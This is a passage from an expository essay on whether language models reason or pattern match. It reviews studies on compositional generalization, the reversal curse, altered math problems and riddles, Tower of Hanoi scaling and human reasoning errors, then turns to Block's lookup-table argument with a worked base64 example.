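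One shared context isn't enough to show that two pairs are equivalent, probably because agreement in a single context is often a coincidence. With 50 tokens, two random pairs lead to the same hidden token 2% of the time. Two pairs that lead to different hidden tokens still agree by chance in any given context 2% of the time. So when two pairs agree in the only context they share, the agreement is about as likely to be a coincidence as a sign of equivalence. If they agree in two contexts, the chance of a coincidence drops to about 2%.

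The researchers also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Pairs with the same hidden token produced similar activations, and the similarity increased when more shared contexts supported the equivalence. Copying activations from one input's run into another's could change the second input's answer to match the first's. The models had therefore formed an internal counterpart of a token that no training example contained, which is more than recall (sense 2).

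### How much data substitution needs

Let n be the number of tokens and N the number of training examples. Chang and colleagues proved that, for a learner that generalizes only within coverage, the N needed to answer every new combination of familiar steps grows as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors:

$$N \sim n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}$$

A rough version of the argument takes five steps:

1. There are n² possible pairs of first tokens and n hidden tokens, so about n pairs lead to each hidden token.
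2. There are n³ inputs, so each one is in the training data with probability p = N/n³.
3. Two pairs both appear with a given third token with probability p². They share np² contexts on average, and when that number is small, the probability of sharing at least k is roughly (np²)^k.
4. For swaps to connect all n pairs that lead to the same hidden token, each pair needs about one equivalent partner. So n(np²)^k has to be about 1.
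5. Solving for p gives n^(−0.5−0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives N.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. In the main experiment, the measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as many examples. Models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion weights had exponents of 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28, so making the model about 20 times larger didn't reduce the need for data. Mamba, a network with a different design, also had an exponent between 2 and 2.5.

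Longer tasks need more data, but writing out the steps greatly reduces the amount. For a task with three steps, the exponent was 2.58. When the researchers trained models to write the hidden tokens before the answer, the exponent fell to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens required 3.4 times as many examples instead of 6. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent. Writing the hidden tokens turns a long task into a series of one-step tasks. But the training data in this experiment supplied the correct hidden tokens, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers has to find useful intermediate steps itself.

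### When one variable acts twice

Suppose a courier chooses a van based on a parcel's size and destination, then sets the price based on the van, the destination and the day. Two parcels in the same van may have different prices, because the destination also affects the price directly. Someone who knows only the prices can't swap one parcel for the other unless their destinations match. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity.

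They tested it with a task in which the second token fed into both rules. Models trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available combinations still failed to generalize fully, and a model with 1.5 billion weights did no better. After 36,000 passes through the data, one model reached 96% accuracy, but it had formed a separate version of each hidden token for every value of the second token. Writing out the steps improved accuracy but did not solve the problem.

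Substitution differs from an algorithm here. A clerk who works out the van and then looks up the price needs each table only once, whether or not the destination appears in both. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may partly explain why language models have had trouble with complex planning, but they didn't test this.

### Two ways past the boundary

Real tasks often have regularities that random tables lack, and a learner can use those regularities to generalize beyond coverage. Chang and colleagues describe two kinds of such generalization but don't claim that the list is complete.

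One kind of generalization relies on a property of a rule that holds for all inputs. In the toy task, the pair BA never appears in training. A learner that knows the first rule ignores order can still infer that BA behaves like AB, so the answer to BAA is C. Similarly, someone who knows that a + b = b + a needs to learn only about half of an addition table.

The other reuses one operation in several places. Suppose both steps of the toy task follow the same rule, and the learner has also seen the single step BC → B. This determines the answer for BCC, which the original six examples did not. B and C give B, and combining that B with the final C gives B again.

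Whether a model can reuse a fact in a new combination can depend on how the network is built. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them. About 5% of the facts appeared in training only on their own. Ordinary transformers failed completely on questions that combined two of these facts, however long they trained, but transformers that ran the same layers more than once learned to answer them.

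The researchers illustrate this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". An ordinary transformer identifies John Lennon in its early layers and looks up his spouse in later ones. If the fact about his marriage is stored only in the early layers, the second lookup can't reach it. Running the layers again gives the second lookup access to the same stored facts. But *DiscoLoop* (2026) also tested looped transformers and found that they still combined facts imperfectly, particularly outside the training distribution.

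A written chain of thought has a similar effect, because the model runs all its layers again after writing "John Lennon". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to write the intermediate step got nearly 100% on facts they had never combined. So ordinary transformers fail here when they have to answer without writing the intermediate step, which reasoning models don't usually have to do.

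### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) give the best-known real example of a failure outside coverage. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each stated in only one order. When the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model's accuracy at giving the name from the description was 0%, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. When the description came first, the model gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time but almost never gave the description from the name.

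GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so it could follow the logic but had trouble reversing facts stored in its weights.

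Chang and colleagues point out that their definition predicts this. To reach "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" by substitution, a model would need examples showing that some other phrase is interchangeable with that title, along with an answer to the question for the other phrase. Sentences that all begin with the director's name don't provide them. What would help is a general property: whenever X is the director of Y, the director of Y is X. (The usual shorthand, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", can mislead. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes, a valid reversal needs the inverse relation, so "parent of" becomes "child of".)

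A model can fail to learn this property even after seeing many facts in both orders. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on 39,800 of 40,000 invented statements, leaving out only the reversed versions of 200 facts. Models trained to predict the next token scored close to 0% on those 200. Models trained to fill in blanks scored nearly 100%, but only if training had sometimes blanked out the entity that the reversed question asks for.

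Even the successful models may not have learned the general property. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple linear test found no consistent mapping between them. The researchers think the models stored two separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated connection. As an example of generalization from a property, Chang and colleagues cite a change to the training method in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) that raised accuracy on reversed questions by about 70 percentage points. That change might also have worked by storing each fact twice, which casts some doubt on the example.

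Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, which widens coverage by adding the missing examples. They argue that without reversed text, even the whole internet wouldn't provide enough coverage, because a famous fact appears in both orders many times while an obscure one may appear only once.

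Newer models do much better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete a fact in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. When GPT-5 answered immediately, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could think first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models.

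These facts may well have appeared in both orders in GPT-5's training data, so this test isn't as clean as the one with invented directors. But it suggests that much of the remaining problem lies in retrieving facts the model has stored. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, found something similar in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The models struggled to name a child when given the parent, so the researchers scored each of 64 candidate names by how probable the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is". Picking the highest-scoring name gave a true child 88% of the time, compared with about 75% for the best method that scored the names in the requested direction, from parent to child.

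A reasoning model could use the same method in its chain of thought, proposing names and checking each in the direction it knows. Neither group showed that models do this. Calderon and colleagues conclude only that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored.

### Limits of the mechanism and limits of models

Chang and colleagues built tasks in which models could generalize only by substitution, and measured how far they generalized. The results therefore apply to language models in general only if language models have no other way to generalize. Arithmetic, grammar and programming have many rules in which order doesn't matter, the same operation repeats or an operation can be reversed, and a model that learned to use these regularities could generalize well beyond its coverage.

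A model may still fail to use them. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences of ordinary text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences can compute the same function. For example, finding a word's most common letter gives the same answer whether or not the letters are sorted first. Models trained only on final outputs did well on new sequences that computed the same function as a training sequence, with 70% accuracy in one comparison. Accuracy was 4% when none of the new sequences did.

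This resembles substitution, but of whole procedures instead of fragments. It also weakens the objection that the limits appear only with random tables, at least for small models that answer directly. Models trained to write each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, but did worse when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions.

The definition is more useful for refuting a claim of pattern matching than for confirming one. A model that reliably answers uncovered inputs isn't relying on substitution alone, but one that answers covered inputs could be using either substitution or a proper algorithm. For example, a learner that had worked out both rules of the toy task would also answer B to CAC. The best evidence for substitution is that a model succeeds where the data support many swaps, does worse where they support few, and fails outside coverage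 on a task that has a regularity to find.

That test requires knowing what was in the training data. Chang and colleagues can compute coverage for 10,000 short examples of equal length, but nobody can do it for the trillions of tokens used to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. For large models, researchers have to choose tasks where they can at least estimate what the training data included, such as ciphers with one version that is common online and others that are rare.

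## What reasoning is supposed to be, and whether people do it

Critics who call a model a pattern matcher usually mean that it does something less than reasoning, so their claim depends on what they think reasoning is. Most research on the subject uses four criteria for reasoning. Researchers have tested many language models against these criteria. They have tested people less often, but people fail them too.

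### Four criteria

A reasoner should apply a rule in the same way whatever the rule is about. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same goes for a mountain or a painting. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses examples like this to explain role-filler independence, the philosophers' term for the idea that a relation works the same way whatever things it relates.

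Reasoning should also be systematic. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that mental abilities come in families, so that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They doubted that neural networks could explain this. Similarly, someone who knows that turning 180 degrees from north leaves a person facing south should know that turning 180 degrees from south leaves them facing north. GPT-4 fell short of this standard when it could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son.

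A third criterion is stability, which Højer's first measure captures: a change that makes no logical difference shouldn't change the answer.

Finally, a reasoner should succeed on unfamiliar problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) define logical reasoning as a person or machine using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They require novelty because a system could otherwise meet the definition by memorizing solutions or imitating steps it had seen.

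A system that does only pattern matching in one of the narrower senses should fail at least one of these four tests. But the tests can't separate reasoning from pattern matching in the broadest sense, because a system that has learned from statistics could pass all four.

Two of the criteria also require judgement, because a researcher has to decide which changes make no difference and guess what a large model has already seen. Both problems come up repeatedly in the experiments.

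### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system's knowledge would let it do in good conditions, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A tired accountant can add up a column wrongly despite knowing how to add, and a child who can't add can still copy the right total from a neighbour.

A single answer doesn't show whether a model has a rule. A model that has the rule can still fail for another reason, as when tokenization hides the letters of "strawberry", and a model without it can get the right answer through recall or a lucky cue.

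The distinction is easy to abuse, because an admirer of a system can blame every failure on performance and a critic can credit every success to memory. Either claim is useful only if it leads to a prediction. If a system knows a rule but fails to apply it, then more time, clearer wording or a sheet of paper should help, and many of its errors should disappear on a second try. If it doesn't know the rule, it should keep making the same errors in the same places.

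Even flawless behaviour wouldn't show what mechanism produced it. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that a system might give answers that don't depend on content while using internal parts that do depend on it. For example, it could have hundreds of narrow rules, one for cities, one for paintings and so on, that all happen to agree.

### School problems with altered details

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran the Apple study that Ash Minhas of IBM took as a sign of "just pattern matching". They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 new tests of 100 questions each. All versions of a question take the same steps to solve.

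They also made some questions longer. One asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute rate drops after ten minutes. The first longer version adds a third rate, and the next also adds a discount on large bills.

The last variation adds a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

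| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

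The effect of new names and numbers is the weakest part of the case. GPT-4o's score barely fell, and o1-mini's rose slightly. Even the larger drops may be due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the original score is itself only a sample, because a model that gets 87% of such questions right in the long run will usually score between 80% and 94% on any particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues now grant that, on those assumptions, the drop isn't statistically significant.

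They also emphasized how much scores varied among the 50 tests. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 3 percentage points. But the scores of a student with an independent 79% chance of getting each question right would vary by about 4 points, so occasional slips could explain the variation.

The irrelevant clauses had far too large an effect for slips to explain, and the errors followed a pattern. Models tended to turn "smaller" into a subtraction and "discount" into a multiplication, whatever the context, which is good evidence that they relied on surface cues. First showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause mostly didn't help, though a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

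Some of these errors have a more charitable explanation. People who set problems usually include information for a reason, so a reader may look for a way to use it. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, while o1-preview and o1-mini left the donated items out of the bill. Many schoolchildren might leave them out too. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a child who really understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused by a change of names, but they didn't test any children.

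The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its strongest model was o1-preview. But the longer questions, which halved the small models' scores, barely affected even that early reasoning model. It also handled irrelevant clauses best, though they still lowered its score by about 15 points.

### Riddles without the trick

A more recent experiment did include people. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

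Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered six questions, three of each type. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind.

| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models invented a trick that the question didn't need. People's most common mistake on the original riddles was to take them too literally.

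Memory seems to be a large part of the explanation. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Earlier models had failed on the altered surgeon riddle in the same way.

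Fascendini and colleagues argue that even if it is sensible to expect a trick, because questions of this kind nearly always have one, the models weren't checking whether the question in front of them needed it. That seems right, but the comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers had to discard only 8 of 600 human answers because the person already knew the riddle, so hardly anyone had a memorized answer to resist. People who do know a story well also miss small changes to it. For example, when asked how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, even though they know the story is about Noah.

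The conditions matter even more for a question about reinforcement learning, because RL with a verifiable reward mainly trains a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. People had paper and unlimited time, while the models had their thinking modes off and instructions to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore left out most of what such training adds.

Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, averaged 91% over the two types of question. There were equal numbers of each, so it must have got at least about 82% of the altered riddles right, no worse than the people did. But newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

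### Puzzles that get longer

Another group at Apple, with some of the same members, tested reasoning models with their chains of thought switched on. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks:

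1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it, using the procedure again.

With n disks, this takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more disks they never succeeded. Models from the same families that didn't write long chains of thought did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, worse on medium ones, and equally badly on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write shorter chains of thought, despite having plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

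Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that many of these failures came from the test. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases, but they point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

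Lawsen also argued that models stopped early to avoid writing out very long lists of moves. One model's answer included this explanation. But by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of the 255.

When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right. The test was small, and the models may have recalled the program, which is a textbook exercise. Still, it shows that they could state the procedure, even though they couldn't carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves.

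Shojaee and colleagues had found much the same thing by putting the procedure in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same point. They got this result for a second puzzle too, Checker Jumping, but the procedure they supplied there was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, and following it by hand is hardly easier than solving the puzzle.

A model's accuracy can collapse as puzzles get larger even if there is no sharp limit on what it can solve. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never fixes a mistake, it will solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused such errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky sampling, but the model would still make a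 mistake whenever its most probable token was wrong.

However, a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. If it had been running the same procedure equally well in both cases, it should have got about equally far.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication, helps to separate the difficulty of writing long answers from other kinds of difficulty. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

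But the same model solved River Crossing for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 moves. This version can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Four or five pairs with a three-person boat need far fewer moves, but the model had much more trouble with these puzzles because very few sequences of moves work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could follow a simple routine through nearly 200 moves without an error, but it couldn't reliably keep track of eight disks. Neither result is well explained by recall or surface cues. They seem more consistent with a system that can follow procedures but becomes unreliable when it has a lot to keep track of. All the models in this exchange date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the exact number of disks matters little now. The exchange also didn't address how many people could correctly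 write down the 255 moves that eight disks require.

### People under the same tests

Psychologists have known for decades that people apply the same rule differently to different subjects. In a card problem that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. People have to choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, but most people leave out the 7. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be old enough, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer, even though the logic is the same.

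Studdiford and Lupyan looked for similar effects by giving people and language models the same questions about everyday cause and effect. Each of the 433 questions described a small scene with one word or phrase missing and offered two ways to fill the gap, so guessing would score 50%. Their main experiment had 142 people and 46 models.

The people got 71% right. They did best when an action had its obvious effect and worse when it had none.

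| Type of question | Example of a right answer | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes an object's state | Water poured into an empty cup makes the cup wet | 92% |
| Action leaves the object's state alone | An empty glass on the table stays dry when Ali fills the sink | 79% |
| Compass direction of something distant | Chicago is still north of Ali after Ali turns around | 64% |
| Compass direction of something nearby | A painting is still north of Ali after Ali turns around | 58% |

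Changing one word in a question could make a large difference to accuracy. People and models both answered correctly that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but both often gave the same answer when the soup was on the table. In a follow-up set of questions, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew on the table. These answers badly fail the first of the four criteria.

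Models tended to do worst on the same types of question as people. Across the categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and that of Gemma 4 12B, the model most similar to them, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Simple word statistics didn't account for the similarity. The researchers collected the main answers in January 2025 and found no sign that any of the participants were chatbots.

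To check whether people made mistakes because they weren't paying attention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and some wrote explanations defending them. The correlation between accuracy on the two occasions was 0.60, and getting a question wrong the first time raised the odds of getting it wrong again almost fourfold. Carelessness could explain some of the errors, but random lapses wouldn't produce even this moderate consistency.

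The stew question is open to the same objection as the donated loaves. A reader told about a stew and a stove may assume that somebody is cooking, because there would otherwise be no reason to mention the stove. If this assumption excuses people's answers, it also excuses a model that finds a use for the five small kiwis. If it excuses neither, more than 99% of people failed to reason about the stew.

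### Switching off parts of a model

Similar mistakes could have different causes, and researchers can't take a participant's brain apart to check. Studdiford and Lupyan did something similar with the models by studying their attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

The researchers first worked out what each head responds to. In the sentence "The painting is north of Ali", replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes the content but not the right answer, while replacing "north" with "south" changes the answer. They ran a model on the original sentence but swapped in one head's activity from an altered sentence, then measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. They counted a head as content-sensitive if the swap mattered more when the content had changed, and as abstraction-sensitive if it mattered more when the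 relation had changed.

When they then switched off Gemma 4 12B's most content-sensitive heads, the model quickly became less similar to people. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way. Switching off content-sensitive heads also hurt the models' accuracy more, so these heads weren't only a source of mistakes.

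Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because the models are pattern matching, and that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching. By this they mean responding to the whole situation, including its particular content, instead of extracting and applying an abstract rule. Their meaning is closest to the surface-cue sense, although their "patterns" include knowledge at many levels of abstraction.

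The experiment with the heads supports this conclusion less strongly than it might seem to. People's accuracy varied with content, so a model can match that variation only by using parts that respond to content. We would expect removing those parts to worsen the match, whatever else the model was doing. The experiment also can't show that people's brains work the same way, because models learn from what people write and could have picked up human habits of judgement through a different mechanism.

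The strongest models are a bigger problem for the idea of a shared mechanism. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, well above the human average. They also resembled people less, because they avoided many human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't look inside either model, but they suspect that better training has taught such models to form abstractions suited to the task, and that the models still match patterns.

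This may be right, but their evidence doesn't show it. They inferred pattern matching from shared errors and from the attention heads that produce them, but they didn't examine the heads of the best models, which make fewer of those errors. The conclusion is reasonable for the smaller models but unresolved for DeepSeek-R1, the clearest example here of a model trained with RL to reason. DeepSeek-R1 did write longer chains of thought for questions that people found harder, which suggests some continuity. It may have started toward the same wrong answers and corrected them, or those questions may simply need more work.

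None of this affects what the experiment shows about people. Most adults would say they know what "north of" means, but 42% of participants' answers about nearby objects were wrong.

### Pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence

If people rely on pattern matching so much, it may be a mistake to treat it as the opposite of intelligence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue this in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, using an unusual kind of translation. They replaced nearly all the nouns, verbs and adjectives in ordinary English passages with random nonsense words, but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". One sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk."

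On its own, this line could mean almost anything that a man might do to an object. But it came from a longer passage that used the same nonsense words elsewhere. Someone "ghunged up a staught zawk" and then "thwuiffed down", which suggests that a zawk is something to sit on. Each sentence limits what the others could mean. Given the whole passage, a model translated the line as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

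The passage came from an unpublished text, and no dictionary lists "zawk", so recall can't explain the translation. A rule that links particular words to particular answers can't explain it either, since the important words were new. The model must have used patterns in how English sentences fit together and knowledge of what people usually do with chairs. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call this pattern matching, in a sense close to learned statistics, and compare it to reading a blurred word using the words around it.

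They present only a few examples and promise fuller results later. In other passages, the model got the gist right but the details wrong. Still, one good translation of this kind is enough to refute the idea that pattern matching has to be shallow. It doesn't show that pattern matching is enough for a long proof, where every step has to be right and a good guess at the gist helps very little.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also reverse the usual contrast between people and machines. In 1854, George Boole published a system of logic that he regarded as the laws of thought. Engineers later built computers on it, and these proved useful largely because they can apply a rule without regard to content, which people find hard. A calculator that can add 3 and 5 can add 5 and 3. Within arithmetic it meets all four criteria for reasoning, yet few people would say that it reasons. By contrast, adults who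 can correctly define an even number often classify 798 as odd, apparently because two of its digits are odd.

### Following a rule on purpose

But people can do better when they try. Someone who says that 798 is odd will usually correct the mistake after thinking about the definition. Most adults can multiply two numbers they have never seen together by writing down the digits and carries, and the method works whatever the numbers stand for. Defenders of the traditional idea of reasoning can say that they meant this ability, and that mistakes about stew are failures of performance.

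Neither paper denies that people have the ability. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that a person who gets the painting wrong can step back and see the error. The disagreement is about where the ability comes from. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas credit it largely to inventions such as written numerals, algebraic notation and diagrams, which let a mind that matches patterns handle larger and more abstract ones. But in written multiplication, a sheet of paper only stores the partial results, and the person still has to know the rule and apply it correctly at each step. So the reply partly succeeds, because with training and something to write on, people can meet the criteria in some subjects, and their everyday errors don't show that they can't.

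A model's chain of thought serves some of the same purposes as a person's written notes, which suggests comparing models and people under similar conditions. A model that has to answer at once is like a person answering a quick question without notes, and both are easily misled by the question's content. A reasoning model with room to write should be compared with a person who has paper and has practised the method. By that standard, the failures at the Tower of Hanoi matter more than the failures at riddles, because the models had the procedure and the space to carry it out.

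People's deliberate rule-following also has limits that critics of language models rarely mention. Studdiford and Lupyan know of no evidence that training in formal methods makes people better at everyday problems like the ones in their paper. Their paper and one by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas both cite a 2025 study in which Banerjee and colleagues reported that children's arithmetic skills don't transfer between practical and academic mathematics. A child may be able to add in one setting but not the other, even though the rule is the same.

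## Lookup table or algorithm: base64 and what is found inside models

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that good behaviour can't prove that a machine thinks, because two systems can give the same answers in different ways. His example is Blockhead, the machine with a stored reply to everything.

### Block's machine and its size

The machine stores every conversation that two people could type in an hour, provided that one side's remarks all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After each later sentence, it picks from the conversations that match everything so far and prints the next line. If the programmers modelled the replies on somebody's aunt, the judge would seem to be chatting with her. Block thinks the machine still has "the intelligence of a toaster",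 because people thought of every line in advance.

Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the person copying them can play. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami argues against Block that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

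Nobody could build this machine. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since the argument is about what the word "intelligent" means. That is fair for a definition, but language models have to fit on real computers, so we can rule out a table that would be too large even when a model's behaviour is consistent with one.

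The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the point about size in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Any conversation people could have is finite, so a table of all such conversations is finite too, and no theorem about what computers can't compute will show that a machine couldn't hold one. The difficulty is how fast the table grows. Covering every exchange of n bits takes up to 2^n entries, so each extra bit can double the table's size. A compact program that gives the same replies must produce most of them without looking them up.

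Some philosophers go further and say that such a program would need abstract concepts and an ability to reason, so it would understand, unlike the table. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to settle a question about minds by size. Block adds that anyone who includes a size limit in the definition of intelligence has conceded that what is inside a system matters.

For language models we need only the modest version, which already applied to multiplying ten-digit numbers. If a model gets random inputs right, and they come from a set too large to store, it isn't relying on recall (sense 2) of whole answers. To find out what it does instead, we need a task simple enough that we can count the alternatives.

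### Encoding "Cat" by hand

Base64 is such a task. Developers use it to write images, email attachments and other data as ordinary text, using 64 characters: upper- and lowercase letters, digits, + and /. The rule is short, every input has exactly one right output, and anyone can generate random inputs that have never appeared online.

A computer stores each ordinary English character as a byte, which is eight binary digits, or bits. Encoding "Cat" takes four steps:

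1. Write the three bytes in a row: 01000011 01100001 01110100.
2. Cut the same 24 bits into four groups of six: 010000 110110 000101 110100.
3. Read each group as a number: 16, 54, 5, 52.
4. Replace each number with a character from a fixed list, in which 0 to 25 are A to Z, 26 to 51 are a to z, 52 to 61 are the digits, 62 is + and 63 is /.

The result is "Q2F0". Longer text goes through the same steps three characters at a time, with one or two equals signs at the end if the last block is short. A decoder reverses the steps, so it reads four bytes for every three it writes, as *Fast Forgiving Base64 Decoding with SIMD Instructions* (2026) notes.

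The output depends on where a character falls within its block. "My Cat" becomes "TXkgQ2F0", which ends in the same "Q2F0" because exactly three characters come before "Cat". But "xCat" becomes "eENhdA==", which has no characters in common with "Q2F0".

We can also write the rule as four small calculations:

$$c_1=\left\lfloor \tfrac{b_1}{4}\right\rfloor,\quad c_2=16\,(b_1 \bmod 4)+\left\lfloor \tfrac{b_2}{16}\right\rfloor,\quad c_3=4\,(b_2 \bmod 16)+\left\lfloor \tfrac{b_3}{64}\right\rfloor,\quad c_4=b_3 \bmod 64$$

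- b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the three bytes, read as numbers (67, 97 and 116 for "Cat").
- c₁ to c₄ are the four numbers that pick out the output characters.
- ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod" gives the remainder after division.

For "Cat", c₂ is 16 × 3 + 6 = 54. No output character depends on more than two of the three bytes.

### Counting the tables

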